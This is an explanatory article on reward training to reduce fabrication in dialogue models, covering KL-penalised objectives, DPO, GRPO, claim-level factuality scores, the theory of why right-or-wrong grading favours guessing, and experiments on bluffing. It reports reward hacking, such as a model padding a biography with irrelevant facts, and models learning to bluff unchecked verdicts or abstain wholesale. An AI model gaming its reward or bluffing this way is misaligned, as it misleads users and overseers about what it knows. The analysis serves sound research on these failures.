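# Reinforcement learning from factual-correctness and preference rewards to reduce fabrication in dialogue models

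## Fabrication and how reward training works

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes state invented facts as fluently as true ones. A fabrication is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Most research papers call it a hallucination. Reinforcement learning is one way to reduce fabrication. Developers have a model answer many questions, give each answer a score called a reward, and adjust the model so that answers like the higher-scoring ones become more likely. A factual reward measures how well an answer agrees with evidence, and a preference reward predicts how much people would like it. Developers can also combine the two. Both are imperfect measures of how truthful and useful a conversation is, so a model can raise its score without becoming more truthful.

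Suppose a user asks a dialogue model who Edwin Tarrow was. Tarrow is a made-up lawyer. Assume that the only reliable record of him is a short encyclopedia entry, according to which he practised immigration law in Leeds, won a deportation appeal in 1964 and retired in 1981. The model could reply in any of these ways:

- Tarrow was an immigration lawyer in Leeds who won a deportation appeal in 1964.
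- Tarrow was a London barrister who defended three cabinet ministers and received a knighthood in 1972.
- Tarrow was a lawyer who worked on a number of cases during his career.
- I don't have reliable information about a lawyer of that name.

Only the reply about the London barrister contains fabrications. The vague reply is true but nearly useless. The last reply is an abstention, meaning that the model declines to give a specific answer. This is the best it can do if it lacks the facts, but unhelpful if it has them. Obscure people make a good test because models do worst on them. In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had models write biographies and checked them against Wikipedia. The share of ChatGPT's claims supported by Wikipedia fell from 80% to 16% as the subjects became rarer.

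### Contradicting a text and contradicting the world

If the user pastes in the encyclopedia entry and asks for a summary, a reply that gives Tarrow's retirement year as 1990 contradicts the supplied text. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a summary claiming that the US drug regulator rejected an Ebola vaccine, when the article reported that the regulator had approved it. Without a supplied text, the reply can only be checked against real-world facts. The same taxonomy's example is the "Parisian Tiger", an invented animal supposedly hunted to extinction in 1885. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) uses "faithfulness" to mean consistency with a source and "factuality" to mean correspondence with real-world knowledge.

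An answer can be factually correct but unfaithful to its source. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. If a model reads it and reports that, according to the document, the games took place in Paris, the answer is right about where the games were held but unfaithful to the text.

Bang and colleagues also want to reserve the word hallucination for output that conflicts with the model's input or its training data. On their view, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 is out of date, but not hallucinating, if it names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) makes the same distinction. It is useful in practice because the remedies differ. Abstention prevents inventions, but correcting outdated answers requires new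 knowledge, which retrieval (fetching documents for the model to read) provides. The definition is awkward to use for a reward, though, because a checker would need to search everything the model was trained on. The automatic fact checkers that produce factual rewards usually consult Wikipedia or the web instead, and they would mark the Tokyo answer wrong. Experiments with such rewards therefore mostly count unsupported claims regardless of their origin.

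### The training loop

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, and developers then fine-tune it on example conversations. Reward training usually starts from there. In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning the model is now a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible next words given the text so far. One round of the loop, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out at length, goes like this:

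1. The training program draws a prompt, say the question about Tarrow, from a stock of prompts.
2. The current policy samples one or more complete answers.
3. A reward function gives each whole answer a single number.
4. An optimiser changes the model's weights so that the words of high-scoring answers become more probable and those of low-scoring answers less so.

Imitation training pushes the model word by word towards one given text. Lambert points out that the model can learn from a reward on the whole response both what a better answer looks like and which answers to avoid.

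Left alone, the loop would chase the score wherever it led. Developers therefore subtract a cost for moving away from a fixed earlier version of the model, the reference policy. The full objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

Here x is a prompt from the set D, y an answer, r the reward, π_θ the policy in training and π_ref the reference. The second term, the KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty, is the average of log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over answers the policy produces. It equals zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows large when the policy favours answers that are very unlikely under the reference. The developer sets β, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in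 *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. A learned reward is accurate only on text resembling its training data, and without a restraint the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues make use of:

$$\pi^*(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Ideal training reweights the answers that the reference model could already give. With β = 0.5, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds against another answer by e², about 7.4. If the reference model gives the correct account of Tarrow a probability of practically zero, a moderate reward will leave that account very unlikely, and probability will shift to whichever other reply scores best. Results in mathematics are consistent with this. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of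 a majority vote among several sampled solutions but not the chance that at least one of them was right. *DeepSeekMath* notes that its narrow set of questions and simple sampling may have contributed, so the result does not prove that rewards can never add ability, but it suggests caution about expecting a reward to teach a model facts it lacks.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

People find it hard to put a number on an answer and easy to choose between two. A reward model is a second network that turns such choices into numbers. Its usual basis is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

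$$P(y_1\succ y_2\,|\,x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The difference between two answers' rewards determines the predicted probability that a person will prefer the higher-scoring one. The probability is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% with a one-point lead, and 88% with a two-point lead. For each recorded choice between two answers to a prompt x, training lowers the loss −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), where r is the reward, σ is the logistic function, y_w is the chosen answer, and y_l is the rejected one. The loss is 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen answer two points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores it two points lower. The loss depends on which answer people chose and not on whether it is true, so the model learns to reward whatever quality people favor, whether that is accuracy or impressiveness.

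Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the separate reward model can be dispensed with. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), turns the exact solution above around, so that the reward appears as β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison of two answers to one prompt that extra term cancels. Substituting the rest into the Bradley–Terry loss gives

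$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Each update makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, and the update is largest when the model ranks the two in the wrong order. A fact checker can supply the pairs instead of people, by scoring several answers and picking a more accurate one and a less accurate one.

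Standard DPO trains offline, on a fixed set of preference pairs. In online training, the current policy keeps generating new answers for scoring. *DeepSeekMath* compared online and offline versions of a simpler method, which fine-tunes the model on its own correct solutions. The two performed about equally well early in training, but the online version did better later, once the policy had become less like the model that generated the fixed data.

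### A group of four answers

The online algorithm in many recent factuality experiments is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath*. It samples a group of answers to one prompt and compares each with the group's average. In its simplest form, the advantage of answer i among N answers is

$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}r_j$$

Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The table applies this to the replies about Tarrow, using made-up rewards. The factual rewards average 0.4 and the preference rewards average 0.5.

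| Reply | Factual reward | Advantage | Preference reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.0 | +0.6 | 0.9 | +0.4 |
| Confident invention | 0.0 | −0.4 | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| Vague | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Abstention | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 | −0.5 |

With these preference scores, training would reinforce the invention. With the factual scores, it would discourage the abstention, because the group contains a correct reply that scores higher. If a second invention replaced the correct reply, the average would drop to 0.15 and the same abstention would have an advantage of +0.05. A group comparison can thus encourage abstaining on questions the model gets wrong and discourage it on questions the model can answer, but only if the developer scores an abstention above an error. The theoretical argument about guessing centres on whether common grading methods do this.

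The original version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that this gives undue weight to questions so easy or so hard that nearly all answers score alike, and many later experiments leave the division out. GRPO does not depend on what the reward measures. For example, *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes two comparison methods that both use GRPO and the same KL-penalised objective, but one uses a graded score for precision, detail and relevance, while the other uses an all-or-nothing score that penalises any factual error.

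### Scoring an answer claim by claim

A long answer usually mixes truth and error, so a single judgment of the whole answer gives little information. Min and colleagues found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences contained both supported and unsupported information. They therefore split an answer into atomic claims, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and check each claim against a chosen source. Factual precision is F/T and detail level is F, where T is the number of claims and F is the number the source supports.

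Take the answer "Edwin Tarrow was an immigration lawyer who practised in Leeds. He won a deportation appeal in 1964 and later became a judge." It yields four atomic claims:

- Tarrow was an immigration lawyer (supported).
- Tarrow practised in Leeds (supported).
- Tarrow won a deportation appeal in 1964 (supported).
- Tarrow later became a judge (unsupported).

Factual precision is 3/4, or 75%, and the detail level is 3. The claim that Tarrow became a judge lowers precision because the encyclopedia entry does not support it, even though the entry does not rule it out. Min and colleagues define the score relative to a named source because sources conflict and readers trust different ones.

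Shortening the answer to "Tarrow was an immigration lawyer" raises precision to 100% but lowers the detail level to 1, so rewarding precision alone would favor the poorer answer. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) counters this with a reward that adds F/(T+1), where F is the number of correct claims and T the total number of claims, a weighted log(1+F) for detail, and a weighted bonus if a judge model prefers the answer to one from a reference model. Before weighting, the four-claim answer earns 0.60 and 1.39 on the first two terms, and the one-claim answer earns 0.50 and 0.69. An abstention, which contains no claims, and an answer whose claims are all false both earn zero on these two terms, so only the judge's bonus can make their rewards differ.

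Detail level counts supported facts, whether or not the user needed them. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds recall, the share of the relevant true facts that an answer includes. Nobody has a complete list of the relevant facts for an open question, so recall has to be approximated.

### Proxies and reward hacking

Every reward described so far is a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for the quality developers want. Reward hacking means raising that score without improving the quality, or while harming it. Chen and colleagues saw a clear case in their early experiments. Asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", their model replied that he was an immigration attorney, added that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law. The answer was high in precision and detail but told the user almost nothing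 about Wildes. The researchers note that, at the extreme, a model could recite the same Wikipedia article in reply to every question.

Lambert distinguishes reward hacking from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. A model that hacks its reward may score just as well on new prompts, because the flaw is in the reward itself. Typically, real quality rises with the proxy reward for a while, then falls as the reward keeps rising. The KL penalty limits how far the policy can move from its starting model, but it doesn't distinguish changes that make answers more truthful from changes that exploit a checker's errors. *DeepSeekMath* raises the related problem that training algorithms in general rely fully on the reward signal, although even a carefully annotated dataset of mathematical reasoning steps contained about 20% wrong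 labels.

### Why preference departs from truth, and why developers use rewards anyway

Asking people which answer they prefer makes sense for a poem, where no fact settles the matter. Lambert contrasts this with asking who the president of the United States is, which has a right answer. The Tarrow question also has a right answer, but a rater who has never heard of him sees two specific, fluent replies and cannot quickly tell which is true and which is invented. The abstention looks unhelpful beside both. Preference data can also reward agreement with the user at the expense of accuracy, which is called sycophancy. Experiments have measured how often raters favour convincing errors.

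Developers can also try to reduce fabrication by giving the model a search engine or instructing it in the prompt to admit uncertainty. Retrieval helps, but the model must still pick the right passages and report them accurately. In the human evaluation by Min and colleagues, the search-based PerplexityAI reached a factual precision of 71.5%, against 58.3% for ChatGPT without search, although copying the right Wikipedia page would have earned a perfect score. These 2023 figures are out of date, but newer systems can still fail in the same ways, such as by copying irrelevant search results. A prompt can only draw on habits the model already has. Further imitation training is risky because fine-tuning a model on new facts can encourage it to hallucinate, according to a 2024 finding cited by Bang and colleagues. Rewards act on the answers the model tends to produce, and they can change its default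 behaviour when no document is available. They can also be combined with the other tools. For example, many fact checkers use retrieval to decide what to reward.

Evidence on whether these rewards reduce fabrication comes from four kinds of research. Theoretical work starts from stated assumptions and derives which answers a scoring rule favours. It can show that an incentive exists, but not how strongly a real model will respond to it. Studies of human judgement record which answers people choose when the accuracy of each answer is known. They show what enters the preference data, but don't establish what a model will learn from it. Controlled training experiments train the same model with different rewards and compare the results. They provide the best evidence about cause, though only for the models, questions and fact checkers they use, and they need an independent check when the same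 checker both trains and grades the model. Observation of deployed systems covers real users and current products, but companies change many things between releases and seldom publish enough to isolate the effect of a reward.

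## What theory says about guessing, abstaining and bluffing

A model can fabricate because it lacks a fact, and also because its training rewarded guessing more than admitting ignorance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain both causes mathematically in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. In 2026, *Nature* published a revised version with new experiments, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

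### Why next-word training produces errors

A model can learn spelling rules from examples and apply them to new words, but it cannot work out a birthday it has not read, however many others it has read, because birthdays follow no such rules. Kalai and colleagues formalize this by comparing writing true statements with sorting statements into valid and invalid ones.

They take a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts V and errors E. They assume that the training text contains no errors at all. For the sorting test, half of the examples come from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as the sorter: it accepts a text if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, and otherwise rejects it. Let err be the probability that the model writes an error, and err_iiv (for "is it valid") the share of examples it sorts wrongly.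 Then

$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

Here δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the texts above the cutoff and the total the training distribution gives them. It measures a weak form of calibration. Next-word training pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a gap could lower its training loss by scaling those probabilities up or down.

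The bound holds for two reasons, one for each kind of sorting mistake. If the sorter accepts a false text, the model gives that text a probability above the cutoff of 1/|E|, which is at least twice the text's weight in the sorting test. If the sorter rejects true texts that make up 20% of the training distribution, a calibrated model must put about 20% of its probability on texts below the cutoff. Few of those can be true when errors far outnumber valid texts (a person has one birthday and 364 wrong dates), so most of that 20% goes to falsehoods.

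For facts without any pattern, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound that depends on how often facts recur in the training data. The singleton rate sr is the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once, divided by the number N of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;\mathrm{sr}-\frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

where E_c is the set of wrong answers to question c. In words, a calibrated model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear only once. Suppose that 20% of the birthdays in 100 million examples appear once. The two correction terms then come to about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so a calibrated model errs at least 18% of the time. With only a million examples the guarantee drops to about 8%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model achieves an error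 rate close to sr, which leaves little room for a stronger bound.

The bound builds on Alan Turing's estimator, which uses the share of items that occur once in a sample (the singleton rate) to approximate the chance that the next item will be new. If the encyclopedia entry is the only text about Edwin Tarrow, the year of his appeal adds to the singleton rate. This doesn't mean that the model gets such once-seen facts wrong. The errors come from questions about equally obscure lawyers whom the training text never mentions.

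The bound still holds when the training text includes many examples of "I don't know", because it already accounts for them. Intuitively, those examples reflect what their writers did not know, which differs from what the model does not know.

The setting is stylised, with each fact random, independent of the others and expressible in only one way. The bound is uninformative for facts that recur often, such as the capitals of countries, which models rarely get wrong. But a low singleton rate does not guarantee accuracy. Books and articles usually appear many times in training data, yet invented references have been a prominent problem. Kalai and colleagues suggest this may be because neural networks store titles poorly compared with a database. Models also make errors unrelated to missing facts. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while the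 reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and counted one.

The theorem also does not make fabrication inevitable. A program that looks up a fixed list of questions in a database and replies "I don't know" to everything else never fabricates. The theorem implies that such a program must have a large δ, meaning that it does not reproduce the statistics of its training text. To reduce fabrication, later training must therefore move the model away from those statistics, and a KL penalty towards a reference model that fabricates will partly counteract that change.

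### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or an abstention. A model with a chance c of being right earns c points on average by guessing and zero by abstaining, so guessing is better whenever c is above zero. Even a model that gives only a 10% probability to 1964 as the year of Tarrow's appeal scores higher on average by stating 1964 as a fact than by abstaining.

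Kalai and colleagues compare two hypothetical models with the same knowledge, one that abstains when unsure and one that always guesses. The guessing model will score higher on any test that grades answers as right or wrong and gives no credit for "I don't know". Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed grade this way. The exception, WildBench, has a language model grade answers on a ten-point scale, but even there an abstention may score below a fair answer that contains fabrications. Developers use such scores to choose data, architectures and training methods, so the advantage of guessing can influence the finished model. When they also use right-or-wrong grades as the training reward, that advantage directly affects the model's weights.

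### A penalty that sets a confidence threshold

An old remedy is to charge for errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and an error −L. A model whose chance of being right is c should answer only if

$$c-(1-c)L>0\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad c>\frac{L}{1+L}=t,\qquad\text{so}\qquad L=\frac{t}{1-t}$$

To make answering better than abstaining only above 75% confidence, the grader sets t = 0.75 and deducts 3 points per error. (The preprint mistakenly lists this penalty as 2, which the *Nature* version corrects.) At a confidence of 0.6, an answer scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so abstaining is better. At 0.9, it scores 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so answering is better. Ordinary grading would favour answering in both cases.

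The grader can get the same effect by giving zero points for an error and t points for an abstention, since stretching and shifting one scale produces the other. C. K. Chow published the underlying rule in 1970. Exams such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT have penalized wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues add the idea of stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. One model can then do best at every threshold by answering exactly when its confidence exceeds the stated level. If the penalty is hidden, a model that suits one threshold loses points at another, and developers are unlikely to agree on a single figure.

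They tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using the 4,326 short factual questions of the SimpleQA benchmark. They compared each model's normal answers with those from a simple method for reducing fabrication, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the answers inconsistent. On ordinary questions, the method lowered the accuracy of all four models, for example from 0.71 to 0.61 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.49 to 0.36 for Grok 4. But it raised all four scores when one point was deducted for each error. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected a method that reduced errors. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the method improved the scores at every penalty. At a penalty of zero, however, the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained, so that result is not evidence about abstention.

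The same experiment exposed a weakness in the threshold rule, which assumes that a model can usefully estimate its own chance of being right. With stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the method, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but far too little. The experiment shows which grading rule would encourage a developer to adopt the method, but it involved no training, so it doesn't show what a model would learn from the same rule as a reward.

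### Objections to the grading argument

In his talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala called the preprint he co-wrote "entirely theoretical". The *Nature* version added experiments, but neither version measures how much fabrication in real products comes from benchmark grading. The review of ten benchmarks shows that the incentive to guess is common. Its strength depends on how developers weigh those scores against customer complaints, preference data and their own tests for fabrication. Kalai and colleagues argue that a few specialised tests cannot offset many headline scores that reward guessing. That is plausible for a developer who chases leaderboard positions, but they offer no data on how developers choose.

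Kalai and colleagues argue that search tools and larger models will not bring accuracy so close to 100% that guessing stops mattering, because some questions will stay unanswerable, such as the birthday of someone who never published it, and right-or-wrong grading still favours a guess whenever a search finds nothing. The argument is sound, but the fewer such questions there are, the less the problem would matter in practice.

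Not everyone agrees on what a hallucination is, as InfoQ's *OpenAI Study Investigates the Causes of LLM Hallucinations and Potential Solutions* (2025) noted in reporting the preprint. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala contains no notion of truth beyond membership in the source of training documents. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a true statement that Wikipedia lacks would count as a hallucination. The newer theory avoids this by taking the division into valid texts and errors as given, so it works with any definition that sorts texts into two groups. But it counts a biography as one error whether it contains one false claim or ten, and it has no category for a hedged guess, which falls between an answer and an abstention. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge both limits and argue that three categories are at least better than two.

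They also concede that real users seldom state a confidence threshold. A good score on open rubrics shows that a model can adjust when told the stakes, but not what it will do when someone just asks who Edwin Tarrow was. To make a model abstain by default, the training reward has to encourage abstention without any instruction in the prompt.

### The same scores inside GRPO

The table shows GRPO advantages for three groups of eight answers to one question, using right-or-wrong rewards and a one-point penalty for errors. The advantages are not divided by the standard deviation.

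| Group of eight answers | Rewards (correct / abstain / wrong) | Average reward | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of the abstention | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 correct, 5 wrong, 1 abstention | 1 / 0 / 0 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 2 correct, 5 wrong, 1 abstention | 1 / 0 / −1 | −0.375 | +1.375 | +0.375 | −0.625 |
| 6 correct, 1 wrong, 1 abstention | 1 / 0 / 0 | 0.75 | +0.25 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
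| 6 correct, 1 wrong, 1 abstention | 1 / 0 / −1 | 0.625 | +0.375 | −0.625 | −1.625 |
| 7 wrong, 1 abstention | 1 / 0 / 0 | 0 | n/a | 0 | 0 |
| 7 wrong, 1 abstention | 1 / 0 / −1 | −0.875 | n/a | +0.875 | −0.125 |

Under right-or-wrong rewards, an abstention always has the same advantage as a fabrication, so training favors neither. If every sampled reply to a question fails to answer it correctly, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group of replies. Adding a penalty for errors makes abstention score higher than fabrication, but abstention is reinforced only when most of the attempted answers are wrong. TruthRL and other short-answer experiments train models with three-valued rewards of this kind, which score correct answers, abstentions and errors differently.

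In a group of n answers with k correct ones, w wrong ones and the rest abstentions, the advantage of an abstention is (wL − k)/n. This is positive exactly when k/(k + w), the accuracy of the attempted answers, is below L/(1 + L), the same threshold t as in the exam setting. During training, the group's measured accuracy therefore replaces the model's own confidence. On a new question there is no group accuracy to use, so the model must have learned some internal sign of which questions it tends to get wrong.

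GRPO can reinforce abstention only if the model sometimes abstains. If it abstains in 1% of its replies to a question, a group of eight replies has about an 8% chance of containing an abstention. Developers may have to train a model that rarely abstains on examples of abstention before a reward can have much effect.

### Rewarding stated confidence

The model could instead answer every question and state how sure it is. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, propose a reward for this called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. It gives one point for a correct answer and subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence q, where the target is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is c, the average reward is

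$$c-\big[c(1-q)^2+(1-c)q^2\big]\;=\;c^2-(q-c)^2$$

The last term is zero when q = c and lowers the reward otherwise, so the best policy is to state the true chance. With c = 0.6, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average and stating 100% earns 0.20. The error must be squared for this to work. If the reward subtracted the absolute difference between q and the outcome instead, stating 60% would earn only 0.12 and stating 100% would still earn 0.20, so the model would get a higher reward by overstating its confidence.

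The point for correctness matters too. Without it, a model could give an absurd answer at 0% confidence and lose nothing, whereas an answer with a 60% chance of being right, reported at 60% confidence, would lose 0.24 on average. With it, the best achievable average reward for an answer with probability c of being right is c², so the model gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

This reward does not encourage the model to abstain, because even an unlikely answer earns slightly more than zero on average if the model states its confidence accurately. If the model replies with 10% confidence that Tarrow won his appeal in 1971, the reply is false but does not present the date as fact, and it helps only users who notice the number. The derivation assumes perfect grading. If a fact checker accepts some false answers, the reward trains the model to set q to the chance that the checker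 accepts the answer, which is higher than the chance that the answer is true.

### When an unchecked claim pays

These calculations treat each question separately and hold the model's ability fixed. In practice, an update on one question alters the replies to others, and success rates change during training. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) analyses both effects in tasks where one reply receives a reward without being checked.

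In one of their tasks a model reads a short Python function and decides whether it works. It can reply BUGGY and give a counterexample, an input on which the function fails, and a program can confirm that. It can also reply CORRECT, which no finite set of tests can prove. The reward pays r for a valid counterexample, 0 for an invalid one, and b for CORRECT whether or not the function works. On a buggy function, CORRECT is a bluff that always earns b, while an attempt at a counterexample earns r with probability p. Let g = pr − b be the average gain from attempting instead of bluffing. If k of the n replies in a GRPO group are bluffs, each kind of reply has the average advantage

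$$A_{\mathrm{attempt}}=\frac{k\,g}{n},\qquad A_{\mathrm{bluff}}=-\frac{(n-k)\,g}{n}$$

Training thus favours honest attempts when pr/b is above 1 and bluffs when it is below 1. With p = 0.7 and b = 0.3, a reward of r = 0.5 for a valid counterexample is enough to favour honest attempts, but a reward of 0.4 is not.

But the model also trains on functions that do work, where CORRECT is the right reply. Reinforcing CORRECT there makes it more likely on buggy functions as well. Bottman and Oblomkov show that, to a first approximation, one training step makes the model more honest on buggy functions exactly when

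$$\frac{\tilde p\,r}{b}>1+\kappa,\qquad\text{where}\quad \kappa=\frac{W_o}{W_t}\cdot\frac{c}{b}\cdot s$$

The weights W_t and W_o measure how many buggy and working functions, respectively, still get mixed replies. Each function adds h(1 − h) to its weight, where h is the probability of the reply BUGGY, so a function with evenly split replies adds 1/4 and one with unanimous replies adds nothing. The success rate p̃ is p averaged with the same weights. On working functions, c is the reward for the right reply minus the reward for the wrong one. The factor s is how strongly an update on working functions changes replies to buggy ones, relative to an update on other buggy functions. Once the model consistently replies CORRECT to working functions, W_o and κ approach zero, leaving the simple comparison of pr with b.

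The derivation covers a single small step and replaces the interactions between individual examples with averages, so it predicts only a direction, and the final outcome has to be found by experiment. Bottman and Oblomkov tested it on the Python task, on arithmetic with abstention, and on a logic task in the language Datalog, where a model decides whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. The reward in the logic task deliberately gives credit for answering "derivable" without a valid proof. They counted a run as collapsed if at most 20% of the relevant replies were honest at the end, and as surviving if at least 60% were. In the table, p is the success rate before reward training, and the last two columns give the tested ratios closest to the threshold on either side.

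| Task and starting model | p | All runs collapsed at pr/b of | All runs survived at pr/b of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, two-level proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| The same after extra training on checked proofs | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Logic, three-level proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| The same after extra training on checked proofs | 0.77 | none | 1.07 |
| Python, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
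| Python, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Arithmetic with abstention, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run above 1 ended in collapse, which is a good result for a rule with no fitted constants. However, many entries come from a single run, and the range for Python is wide.

Some runs survived at ratios slightly below 1 because the model improved quickly enough, as a control experiment showed. Bottman and Oblomkov compared the normal reward, given only for attempts that the checker accepts, with a lottery that rewarded attempts at random. Both gave the same average reward at the start, but only the checker's rose as the model improved. On the two-level logic task at a ratio of 0.95, all four runs with the checker first became less honest and then recovered to between 68% and 85%, while all four lottery runs collapsed. With the checker, the success rate rose from 0.77 to about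 0.87, enough to lift the ratio above 1 before the attempts died out. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race between improving attempts and spreading bluffs. On the three-level task at a ratio of 0.92, they recorded a forecast before the runs were done, giving each checker run a 4–13% chance of recovery. None of the three recovered within 160 steps.

The term κ accounts for an early dip in runs just above the threshold. On the two-level logic task at ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, honesty fell from 99% to between 84% and 94% and then climbed back. The dip was much deeper on Python, where at 1.25 the Qwen coder stopped reporting bugs altogether and had recovered only to 39% after 100 steps. A developer who looked at this run early would have judged the reward a failure. When Bottman and Oblomkov trained the coder on buggy functions alone, the dip disappeared, but by step 30 the model was also calling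 every working function buggy.

If the reward for honest bug reports is too high, models also start reporting bugs in working functions. The theory put the limit at a ratio of about 2.2 for both Python models. After 100 steps at a ratio of 2, they still called 79% and 78% of working functions correct, close to their starting levels. At a ratio of 3, they called 45% and 52% correct. Each figure comes from one run. For the logic task, starting with a high reward and lowering it once the model had improved worked better than using the lower reward throughout. On three-level proofs, models trained this way stayed at least 67% honest, while models trained with the lower reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15%.

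At least on this task, reward training changed what the collapsed models reported but left intact their internal distinction between derivable and underivable statements. Before reward training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to separate the two kinds of statement. When they applied the same probe unchanged to ten collapsed models, it still ranked a random pair of statements correctly 92–99% of the time.

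All of this assumes a checker that makes no mistakes about the replies it tests. That is possible for proofs and program runs, but the fact checkers used for dialogue are less reliable. Bottman and Oblomkov relate their threshold to a result by Rad and colleagues (2026) that a noisy checker reverses learning exactly when it accepts bad answers more often than good ones. A checker can therefore make some errors and still improve a model on average. The danger is greatest for the kinds of claims that the checker systematically misjudges, or that it cannot look up and accepts anyway.

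### Paying too much for "I don't know"

Abstention fits the same scheme with the roles reversed. "I don't know" now gets the guaranteed reward without a check, an answer is the attempt, and collapse means claiming ignorance of things the model could have answered. Suppose the rewards are 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for an error. Adding λ to every reward leaves the advantages unchanged and gives a reward of b = λ for abstaining and r = 1 + λ for a correct answer. Setting pr = b then gives a threshold penalty of λ = p/(1 − p).

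Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model that solved 70.1% of the grade-school arithmetic problems it answered. Its threshold penalty is 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. Before reward training, the model abstained on 2% of problems.

| Penalty per error | Accuracy at which answering pays | pr/b at the start | Problems on which the model abstained after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 1.90 | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
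| 1.88 | 65% | 1.07 | 3% |
| 2.93 | 75% | 0.94 | about 6% |
| 9.38 | 90% | 0.78 | 99% or more (two runs) |

At a penalty of 2.93, the model needed 75% accuracy on the problems it answered. It passed that level within 40 steps and kept answering. At a penalty of 9.38, it needed 90% but had reached only 80% in one run and 77% in the other when it stopped answering. It then abstained even on the problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

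The exam rule instead predicts that a student who knows their own chances would respond to a harsh penalty by leaving the hard questions blank and answering the easy ones. At a penalty of 2.93 the model did a little of this, abstaining on 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight attempts and on 1% of the rest. At the extremes it behaved as if it had one policy for all problems, answering most of the hard ones when the penalty was very low and none of the easy ones when it was very high. Its average accuracy predicted its behavior much better than its chance on each problem did.

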